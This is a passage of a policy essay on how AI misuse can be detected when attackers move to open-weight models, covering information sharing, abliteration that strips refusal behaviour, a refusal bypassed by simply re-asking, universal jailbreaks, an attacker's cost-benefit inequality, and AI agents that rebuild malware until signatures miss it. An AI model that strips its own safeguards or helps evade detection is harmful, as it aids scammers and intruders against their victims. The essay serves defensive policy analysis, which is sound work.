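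To show how much a second source can add, the essay cites Google, which compares its records of how attackers use Gemini with evidence from real break-ins, such as the malware left behind. A company that runs a model but doesn't investigate break-ins would need a partner's evidence to make the same comparison.

In August 2026 an industry coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, made a different proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participants would have to disclose certain incidents involving AI agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. The Linux Foundation argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that companies often investigate such incidents internally, so others can't learn from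 them. SAFE could help companies correct common weaknesses, but reports of past incidents are less useful for stopping an attacker who is currently moving between providers.

Both proposals depend on companies' willingness to disclose their failures. A provider that reports a large distillation campaign also reveals that its safeguards allowed millions of exchanges. Details of how it connected the accounts would help competitors build better defences but, if leaked, would also help attackers. Some of the companies that could contribute are also suspects. An information-sharing body that included Alibaba and Moonshot would cover more of the AI market, but Anthropic would have good reason not to tell it about an investigation into either company.

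The law is another obstacle. Email addresses and network addresses can be personal data, so a company that shares them in Europe needs a legal basis for doing so. Competition law can also be a problem if rival companies agree to refuse the same customer. They can reduce that risk by sharing evidence and each deciding separately whether to refuse the customer.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies some protection from lawsuits and competition law when they shared information about cyber threats, provided they removed irrelevant personal details. But the act had an expiry date, and it lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025. It was also written for threats to computer systems, so it is poorly suited to a romance scam that involves no hacking.

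Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly labels a security researcher's account as criminal and four others copy the decision, the researcher loses access to five services. The five bans may then look like independent evidence, even though they all came from the same error. An exchange can limit the damage by recording where each signal came from and letting people correct it, but innocent customers can't challenge a signal they don't know about.

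## Open-weight models and the loss of visibility

Attackers who use stolen keys, resellers or hundreds of accounts are hard to recognise, but their requests still reach a company that could examine them. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company receives the requests, so the model's developer has nothing to examine or share with other companies.

### What the developer can no longer see or do

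A developer that hosts its own model can examine prompts, replies, the model's internal activity and each customer's account history. The developer sees none of this when the model runs on an attacker's hardware, so it can't link one user to another.

The developer also loses the power to ban people and to correct the model later. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, general-purpose tricks for getting past safeguards, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix those for every customer at once, but no developer can fix a copy on someone else's computer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this loss as permanent, because people can keep copying and sharing the weights.

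The weights keep one safeguard, the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but users can remove it. A common method is abliteration, which Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, traces to a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues. They found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused, and that removing this part made models much more willing to answer. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, lists over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

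Attackers may not need an abliterated model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

### Who else can still see something

In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, jyn (2026) estimates that the hardware needed to run GLM-5.3 Flash at home, a Chinese model designed to be cheap and fast, costs roughly $5,000 to $15,000, and larger models need more expensive hardware. Many people therefore rent a server or pay a company to run an open model for them. Those companies can see some of the activity that the model's developer can't.

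| Where the model runs | What others can ordinarily see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own computer | Nothing the attacker types | Nothing |
| Rented server | The customer's name and payment, hours of use, network traffic; usually not the prompts | Close the account |
| Third-party API | Prompts, replies, accounts and payments, unless the host keeps no records | Filter requests, ban customers |
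| Model-sharing site | Who uploads a model, how they describe it, how often people download it | Remove the model or restrict access |

A company that serves an open model through an API could watch its customers much as OpenAI and Anthropic watch theirs. One experiment suggests that hosts make little use of this position. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe how the research group Epoch AI had GLM-5.3, a larger model from the same family, build working attacks on the Firefox browser. The researchers spent over $100,000 on API access. They told the model it was doing a security exercise, but otherwise their actions looked the same as a real attacker's. They triggered no safeguards at any host, including Z.ai, the company that developed the model. (Z.ai is the name that Zhipu uses outside China.)

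A model-sharing site can't see what people ask a model, but it can learn a lot about where the model came from. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a way to find uncensored models from their metadata on Hugging Face. For example, the developers of one model started from another that had no moderation and trained it on three datasets deliberately stripped of safety material, so the result was likely to be uncensored. The researchers mapped the links between models and datasets, labelled a small number of them as censored or uncensored, and used machine learning to predict the rest from those links. A site could use this method to find uncensored models that their uploaders don't advertise as such.

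Removing a model is less effective than finding it. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for "offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 and an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1. Models can also move between sites. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the sharing site Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people's likenesses after pressure from payment processors. Users had downloaded the models and uploaded over 5,000 to Hugging Face.

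### An attacker's choice

Hosted models are often more capable, so an attacker who leaves them may give something up. A simple inequality describes the choice. The attacker does better with a hosted model when

*g × V > p × L*

Here *g* is the extra chance of success that the hosted model gives, *V* the value of a successful attack, *p* the chance that the provider cuts the attacker off, and *L* what the attacker loses if that happens. The table uses invented numbers.

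| Situation | Gain from hosted model | Expected loss from being cut off | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-point advantage, $10,000 prize, 25% chance of losing $3,000 | $1,000 | $750 | Hosted |
| The advantage narrows to 5 points | $500 | $750 | Open |
| 10-point advantage, but the provider catches 40% | $1,000 | $1,200 | Open |
| 5-point advantage, but a ban costs only a $20 account | $500 | $5 | Hosted |
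| 5-point advantage, $100,000 prize | $5,000 | $750 | Hosted |

In the first case, the attacker leaves once the hosted model's advantage falls below 7.5 points. Better detection can also drive the attacker out, as the third row shows. Leaving still hurts the attacker, who had been $250 better off per attempt with the hosted model, but the provider can no longer see what the attacker does next.

The fourth row may explain why many scammers stay with hosted models they could easily do without. If a banned scammer can be back at work within minutes, even a small convenience is worth the risk of a ban. Identity checks make a ban harder to recover from, but they also give attackers a reason to leave hosted models.

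Hardware costs give attackers a reason to stay on the hosted model, at least if they attack only occasionally. A $10,000 computer adds $500 to the cost of each attempt if the attacker makes 20 attempts, but only $10 if they make 1,000. In the second row, the extra $500 would be enough to keep the attacker on the hosted model.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, published in June 2026, predicts that attackers will probably leave hosted APIs if any of three conditions holds:

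1. Open-weight models become roughly as cost-effective.
2. Providers' safeguards become too restrictive for attacks.
3. Most attacks don't need the most capable models.

Open models can meet the first condition even if they are less capable, because an attacker can run a cheap model for longer or try more often. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so one attempt with Opus cost as much as 44 with DeepSeek. An open model that succeeds only once in 20 attempts at a harder task would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 44 attempts, if the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts work well for finding a way to exploit a program on the attacker's own machine, but they are much riskier against a live network, where the failures might alert the victim.

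The second condition can hold even if the provider never bans anyone. Suppose that, without safeguards, an attacker would succeed in 40% of attempts with a hosted model and 30% with an open one. If safeguards block a quarter of the attempts on the hosted model, its success rate falls to 30%, the same as the open model's. The essay says Claude Fable 5's very strict safeguards probably make attacks harder.

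The third condition probably already holds for many scams. Language models could write persuasive phishing emails in 2024, and current open-weight models are far more capable.

### How far behind open models are

Estimates of the gap differ because they measure different skills and compare models in different ways. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares old and new models on one scale, the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. For each open model, Raschka found the day when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, and the leading proprietary model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368.

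The gap seems to be larger for hacking than for general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. AISI used short hacking tasks and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results from new ranges with stronger defences. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average for general ability.

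| Test | Open model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Average of leading open models | 4 months |
| Hacking index, October 2026 (Lee and Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Short hacking tasks, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Cyber ranges, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
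| New cyber ranges, December 2026 (AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months when the weights came out |

The gap also changes over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and it fell another day behind each day after that. An attacker who relies on open models therefore gets sudden improvements, each followed by months of falling behind.

Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions or tune their models to do well on them, but that would not help an attacker facing an unfamiliar network.

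Attackers also care more about success rates than about how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, but says both open and closed models can handle tasks that take less than eight hours. Mozilla has an interest in this conclusion because it supports open-source AI, but AISI's cyber ranges show a similar pattern. On a 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. An attacker who needs help only with the early steps would gain little from the hosted model.

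A developer can reduce an open model's hacking ability before releasing it. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. If its success in real attacks fell by the same 9.5 points, an attacker pursuing a $10,000 prize would lose an average of $950 per attempt, more than the $750 lost to the threat of a ban in the earlier example. Every downloaded copy has the reduced ability, although a determined user could retrain the model on hacking material.

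Even so, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored far above its predecessor's 33%. AISI found that it matched Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June, on three new cyber ranges, though neither model completed the hardest one. Removing the training material made Kimi weaker than it would otherwise have been, but it was still the most capable model for hacking that anyone could download.

Closed models may have contributed to these gains. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

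### Whether attackers have left hosted models

Some attackers have already used local models for work that a hosted model refused. OpenAI's February 2026 report described Chinese influence operators who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign. ChatGPT refused, but they went ahead without it and also used models they ran locally. OpenAI learned this because the operators later asked ChatGPT for help with reports on their work.

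OpenAI's June report shows that other influence operators were still using ChatGPT. The Russian operators of Dark Clark, exposed in October, were also using it. Even a state-backed group with its own models may prefer ChatGPT for polishing a report.

Criminals who claim to have stopped using hosted models may still depend on them. Google investigated Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as a self-hosted AI for criminals, and found that it relied on commercial models. Running a large model for many customers takes money and skill, so reselling access to someone else's can be easier. The companies running those commercial models could see requests that Xanthorox's customers may have thought were hidden from everyone.

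*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a study by Dupont and colleagues of criminals' online discussions from January to July 2025. The criminals debated which models to use but were generally sceptical that AI was useful for attacks. Models have improved so much since then that those opinions are probably out of date.

Most of this evidence comes from before August 2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. It shows that some attackers combined local and hosted models, but it doesn't show a general move away from hosted ones. A provider's own records would be a poor way to detect such a move. Suppose 1,000 attackers use a provider's model and the provider catches 20% of them, or 200. The next year, half of the 1,000 leave, but better detection lets the provider catch 40% of the rest, which is again 200. Its published count would be the same, although it could no longer see 500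 of the attackers.

The attackers who leave a platform for open-weight models may be the most capable ones. They have the skill to run their own models, and more to lose if an investigator reads their prompts. The attackers who remain would then be less skilled on average, and the provider might wrongly conclude that all attackers had become less sophisticated.

### The dispute over cyber risk

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own from start to finish, and limited access to trusted defenders. In August, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at hacking that the company would delay releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

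Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3's safeguards were still weak. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious actors. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in emphasising the risks of open models. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had already found that the safeguards on the earlier GLM-5.2 did not stop it from helping to develop attacks on software.

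Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert expected more incidents, but thought they would look like existing trends speeding up.

"Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities, came later that month. One was in GitLab, a platform where companies store their code. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert wrote that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive change that the software industry would have to make under pressure. Lambert also saw security responders' heavy workload as a sign that the system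 was working, since they were finding and fixing the flaws.

Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, which Lambert discusses, shows that an attacker can now use an open model to find and exploit a flaw in the browser. Mozilla's fixes can appear in its public code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 read these fixes, identified a flaw in the current version and built a web page that could exploit it. Anyone who visited the page in that version of Firefox would unknowingly send the attacker a file from their computer.

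GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Once the researchers had built their test environment, each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on them.

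Lambert points out that after finding a flaw, the attacker still has to get people to visit the page. Scammers already know how to do this with adverts and emails. If 10,000 people visit, a $1,000 exploit costs ten cents per visitor. But the need for visitors gives other operators a chance to detect the attack, even though the model's developer can't.

The lack of visible harm is also hard to interpret. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement, and notes that many investigations never establish whether the attacker used AI. If attackers used GLM-5.3 in 100 break-ins during its first month, victims reported 15, and investigators recognised AI's role in a tenth of those, the public would hear of one or two. A month without visible harm is therefore weak evidence that attackers weren't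 using the model. It is much better evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, because people would notice if hospitals or power grids stopped working.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), by Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a rarer kind of harm, a major cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists. It ends with nine predictions that later events could prove wrong. In a pre-mortem, analysts imagine that a disaster has happened and look for its causes. This can identify weak points but can't show how likely the disaster is.

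Pooled traffic already did little to help stop such rare attacks, so the main protection lost with open weights is the classifier that can block a single dangerous request. Someone who runs the model privately can run it without the classifier.

People also disagree about whether sharing sites should host models without safeguards. Stokel-Walker notes that Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed for hacking, but a model without safeguards may have other uses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing refusals, says the tool simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering ready-made versions to everyone is different.

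Woodward's distinction matters because most attackers aren't experts. A ready-made model reduces the skill needed to leave a hosted service, so a site that removed such models could keep some less skilled attackers on hosted services, where providers can see them. But the number of models on the site is a poor measure of the danger because it doesn't show how many people use them or what they ask.

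### What defenders gain from open models

Defenders can also use open-weight models, and some have good reasons to run them on their own systems. A hosted model may refuse to analyse malware because a defender's request can look like an attacker's. A bank or hospital may also be unwilling to send confidential records to another company. AISI lists private hosting, low cost and the freedom to adapt a model among the benefits of open weights. A defender's copy also keeps working if the developer withdraws or changes the hosted version.

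Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when AI agents hacked it in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, called that overstated. Delangue is right that defenders can easily reuse a good tool. But attackers can download the same tool and test their methods against it to find gaps, and no operator can see them do it.

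Open-weight models could be especially useful to operators that examine large amounts of traffic. A mailbox provider could run one on suspicious emails without sending its customers' messages to a model provider. The models' low cost makes it practical to check more activity, but the operator still has to keep false positives rare.

The lag between closed and open models also gives defenders time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Less than five months passed between Anthropic's announcement in April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and many organisations take longer than that to update old systems.

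Published fixes can also help attackers, as the Firefox experiment showed. GLM-5.3 took less than two days to build an attack. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, so if a fix becomes public at a random point in that cycle, users wait more than two days for it about 71% of the time. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to release them.

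Companies that host open models can restore some of the lost visibility by adding their own safeguards. The French AI company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A host could use it to screen requests to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, and combine the results with account histories to find customers who repeatedly ask for help with attacks. Those customers could still move to a host that doesn't screen requests, or run the models on their own hardware.

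## Detecting abuse at the point of delivery, payment or intrusion

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can hide every prompt from the model's developer, but most of the model's output does no harm until it reaches someone else. A scam email has to arrive in an inbox, a victim has to pay, and malware has to run on somebody's computer. If other companies watch those steps closely enough, it may matter less that the developer can't see the prompts.

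### The case for defending where harm occurs

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in general terms. They point out that phishing emails are ordinary emails. One might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The attachment does the damage, and the model that wrote the email has no access to it. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Similarly, a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories, then add the misleading context.

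Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly at "attack surfaces", the places where attackers use a model's output. An email scanner, for example, works the same way whichever model wrote the message. They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also accept that companies hosting models are in a useful position to detect misuse, because it is much easier to judge an account after hundreds of requests than each request as it arrives. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse.

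The essay *AI security policy* similarly concludes that society has to manage what happens downstream, because sophisticated users can already run open models without restrictions.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects that some safeguards belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. An example from biology supports this objection. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request about making chikungunya more transmissible long before any supplier or laboratory could have noticed a problem.

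Companies further downstream often lack context too. A bank doesn't see the romance scam messages that led to a payment, and an email asking a finance director for an urgent transfer may have no attachment to scan. Monitoring the later steps helps only if it provides evidence that isn't in the text.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify restricting what companies release. They concede that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. But they consider restrictions on models brittle, because such restrictions rely on a single chokepoint and open models are only months behind. They would rather spread defences across society, although they admit that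 governments have so far invested little in this.

### Following spam to the bank

The best evidence for a downstream chokepoint comes from spam that advertised illegal goods. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues investigated which of the spammers' resources would be hardest to replace.

"Click Trajectories: End-to-End Analysis of the Spam Value Chain" describes an email advertising Viagra that a botnet sent in October 2010. The link led to a domain registered nine days earlier with a Russian registrar. A server in China directed visitors to the shop, which ran on a machine in Brazil, and a server in Turkey took the payment details. A bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and a supplier in Chennai, India, posted the order, which arrived ten days later. The spammer handled only the advertising, typically for a commission of 30% to 50%. An "affiliate programme"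 ran the shop and arranged payment and delivery.

The researchers collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam. Their software visited sites on the domains that accounted for 98% of those links, and grouped sites with very similar pages. The researchers then concentrated on shops selling medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. These shops used 69,002 domains but belonged to only 45 programmes.

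The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, using a different prepaid Visa card each time. Banks authorised 76 of the payments and completed 56. The card issuer gave the researchers its transaction records, which showed that only 13 banks had collected the payments for the sellers. After weighting the programmes by how much spam advertised them, the researchers found that three banks served over 95% of the trade.

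| Resource | Concentration | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | One registrar had almost 40% of the domains | Under $1 for a domain bought in bulk |
| Web hosting | One company hosted over 10% of the web servers | $5 to $200 for a thousand hijacked computers |
| Bank | Three banks served over 95% of the trade | Fees, and days or weeks of checks |

The researchers kept ordering from the main programmes for another four months. Many programmes changed banks, but only one new bank appeared. The 95% figure assumes that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the test purchases.

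Visa's network had carried every one of these payments, and all the software payments and 85% of the pharmacy payments had the right category code for the seller's business. But a payment record could show only that a pharmacy had made a sale, not that spam had brought in the customer. The researchers established that link by reading the spam and then buying the product. A card network may therefore need outside evidence to know which payments to stop, even when it sees all of them.

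### What happened when payment accounts closed

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for high-risk sellers, and brand owners began to use test purchases against counterfeiters. After buying a fake, the brand owner complained to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and demanded that it act or face fines.

In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 programmes for two years and made 429 successful purchases. After a complaint, the seller's account nearly always disappeared within 30 days.

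Losing an account was expensive because banks commonly held back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds. A programme with steady sales that forfeited 180 days of this held-back money would lose 18 days' revenue. Savage (2013), who worked on both studies, put profit at 16.3% of revenue, so the loss would equal about 110 days' profit.

The table shows what happened after programmes stopped using an account, with and without a complaint.

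| Next purchase from the programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed, as did all later ones | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly pushed programmes to change banks, but these figures show little sign that they put more programmes out of business. The results differed by product. For counterfeit software, purchases stopped working after 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that didn't. The numbers are small, but criminals' own messages support them. One participant in a Russian-language forum wrote, "All OEM affiliate programs have closed", using the trade's term for counterfeit software.

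The software company behind most of these complaints had targeted every programme and pursued each new account. Two programmes survived by dropping that company's products and continuing to sell counterfeits of other brands.

Pharmacies were more profitable and faced less consistent pressure, so more of them adapted. About 10% of pharmacy payments had the wrong category code in 2010, but nearly 70% did by the last two months of the study. Some pharmacies tried to keep out investigators by phoning new customers or demanding photo identification. This also drove away real customers, and one affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. The filtering continued anyway, and McCoy (2016) later described payment processors that screened out test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

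Sellers of counterfeit software also tried PayPal and Bitcoin, without much success. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied two years of leaked records from the booter vDOS and found its customers similarly reluctant to switch to Bitcoin.

Those customers knew what they were buying and could go elsewhere. Fraud victims are more likely to follow instructions, because they believe paying will get them something they badly want. In February 2026 OpenAI exposed scammers who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money people had lost to earlier scams. They told victims to pay in cryptocurrency and send screenshots as proof. Card networks don't carry such payments and so can't stop them, which makes the three-bank bottleneck a poor guide to scams like this one.

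### Why an audience is harder to get than text

The same OpenAI report includes an unusually direct comparison of AI-written posts. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven posts in response to one prompt. Six of them appeared on X, each from a different account. The most popular received over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular received 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

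OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the posts. The evidence is thin because there were only six posts, and their wording differed. The larger account also got about one view for every four followers, compared with one for every 15 on the smaller account, so follower numbers can't explain the whole difference in views. But an account with 827 followers will struggle to reach 150,000 people however well a model writes. Even though AI can produce a thousand posts for almost nothing, an established audience still takes time or money to acquire, and a platform can take it away.

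Scammers also need to reach their victims. OpenAI judged, from evidence it warned was fragmentary, that a scam's method of distribution plays a significant role in its success, however much of the work AI does. Date Bait found its victims through targeted adverts. If the scammers had written those adverts with a private model, the advertising platform could still have seen who paid for them and which men they targeted.

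Platforms can also find suspicious accounts without reading what they publish. In an operation that OpenAI called No Bell, a user who was probably in Russia wrote articles for Facebook Pages that posed as African news outlets. Facebook's public information showed that some of the Pages had administrators in Russia and Ukraine. One, "Kenya Watchtower", was previously called "Farmtown5". Meta removed the Pages and gave OpenAI the lead that started its investigation. OpenAI doesn't explain how Meta found them, but the administrators' locations and the name change would be good reasons to look more closely, regardless of what the articles said. WhatsApp relies on similar evidence to find abusers of its encrypted service.

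The Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi is better evidence that downstream defences can work when a model provider sees little. The campaign went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. According to the operator's own status report, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Of the posts OpenAI could find, no YouTube video had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108.

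Influence operations can avoid social media platforms by placing articles on news websites. The Facebook Pages of one operation, No Bell, had few followers, but African news websites published its work under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who doesn't seem to exist. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline. An editor who receives one of them has no easy way to compare it with submissions to other newspapers, and no platform operator sees all the submissions.

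Attackers can also use a platform's defences against their targets. The Chinese operators claimed to have provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about the replies. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted the dissident's account, but not that the complaints were the cause.

### Malware that AI agents rebuild

Defenders have a harder task with network intrusion because the attacker may need only one way in and can prepare for the defences in advance. Security products often recognise malware by its signature, a pattern found in files that defenders have already examined. Hackers used to have to rewrite their tools each time defenders added a new signature.

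The Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used AI agents to rebuild its malware each time a security product detected it. The agents identified the part that had triggered the detection, changed it and tested the new version. Once nothing detected the new version, they placed it on disposable servers, ready for use. Some of the malware also froze security updates on the victim's computer so that it would not receive new signatures.

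A rough formula shows why speed matters. If defenders take *D* hours to recognise each version and the attacker takes *R* hours to replace it, the attacker has undetected malware for this share of the time:

*D / (D + R)*

If the attacker and the defenders each take five days, the malware works half the time. If AI agents cut the attacker's time to two hours, the malware works 98% of the time, and defenders would also need to respond within two hours to bring that back down to half.

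Anthropic argues that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, "at least in theory". This argument applies to signatures, which are among the easiest traces to change. GTG-20006 also had to log in to victims' accounts, copy whole mailboxes and link victims' WhatsApp accounts to its own browsers. It changed settings at companies that run hotel Wi-Fi so that guests' traffic went to its servers. Rebuilding a file to change its signature doesn't hide any of these actions from an email provider or a security company. Microsoft described the hotel method publicly in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report.

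Despite these other chances to detect it, the group still caused serious losses. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took email from at least eight. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to watch for AI that could automate a whole attack, from studying the target to hiding the traces, so that society would have time to prepare. GTG-20006 automated most of those steps.

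Anthropic could describe the rebuilding process because the agents ran on Claude. If the group had used an open-weight model on its own servers, defenders could have studied only the malware and its effects.

### An exploit found before criminals used it

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals preparing to attack many organisations at once. They had a zero-day exploit, a way to use a flaw the software's developer doesn't yet know about. The exploit bypassed the second login step on a popular tool for managing computer systems, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password.

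Google was highly confident that the criminals had used AI to find and exploit the flaw, because their code had tutorial-style explanations, textbook formatting and a severity score that the model seemed to have invented. Google did not believe they had used Gemini. The company told the developer about the flaw, and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

The case shows that defenders can sometimes find an AI-built weapon without seeing the prompts. But the only clues pointing to AI were comments and formatting, which a more careful criminal could easily delete. Google doesn't explain how it got the exploit, so it is hard to judge how often defenders could repeat this. The criminals may also have been easier to catch because their plan for mass exploitation involved several groups working together, whereas a spy who wanted to enter one network could have kept the exploit private.

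Finding flaws also leaves few traces outside the model. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a Chinese-speaking group, including university students, that had Claude search for flaws around the clock. One part of the project, which examined network equipment firmware, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic could see this because the group used its model. Someone who downloads the same firmware and studies it with an open-weight model may be invisible until they attack.

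### How the harms compare

The table compares six kinds of harm, assuming that the attacker uses a private model.

| Harm | Operator with a broad view | What it sees | Is one success enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk scams | Mailbox providers, messaging services, advertising platforms, banks | Senders, adverts, complaints, receiving accounts | No, scammers need a steady supply of victims |
| Card fraud | Card networks and processors | Every attempt to use a card | No, most single thefts are small |
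| Influence operations | Social media platforms | Accounts, administrators, followers, timing | Rarely, though one article in a trusted outlet can reach many people |
| Network intrusion | Cloud and email providers, security companies | Logins, copied mailboxes, malware on protected machines | Often |
| Exploit discovery | None | Nothing until someone shares or uses the exploit | Yes, one flaw can expose thousands of systems |
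| Biological misuse | None, but DNA synthesis companies see their own orders | The DNA sequence and the customer | Yes |

The last column matters as much as how much the defender can see. Suppose downstream defences stop 99% of attempts. A scammer who makes 10,000 attempts gets about 100 victims instead of 10,000, which may not cover the scammer's costs. But an intruder who makes 100 independent attempts on a network still has a 63% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

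For biological weapons, the nearest equivalent to a payment network is a company that makes DNA to order. It can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. These checks work whether the customer learned what to order from a hosted model, a private one or a textbook. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing protections against bioterrorism, such as restrictions on dangerous materials and equipment, will also work against terrorists who use AI. Their later essay calls for better screening of DNA orders.

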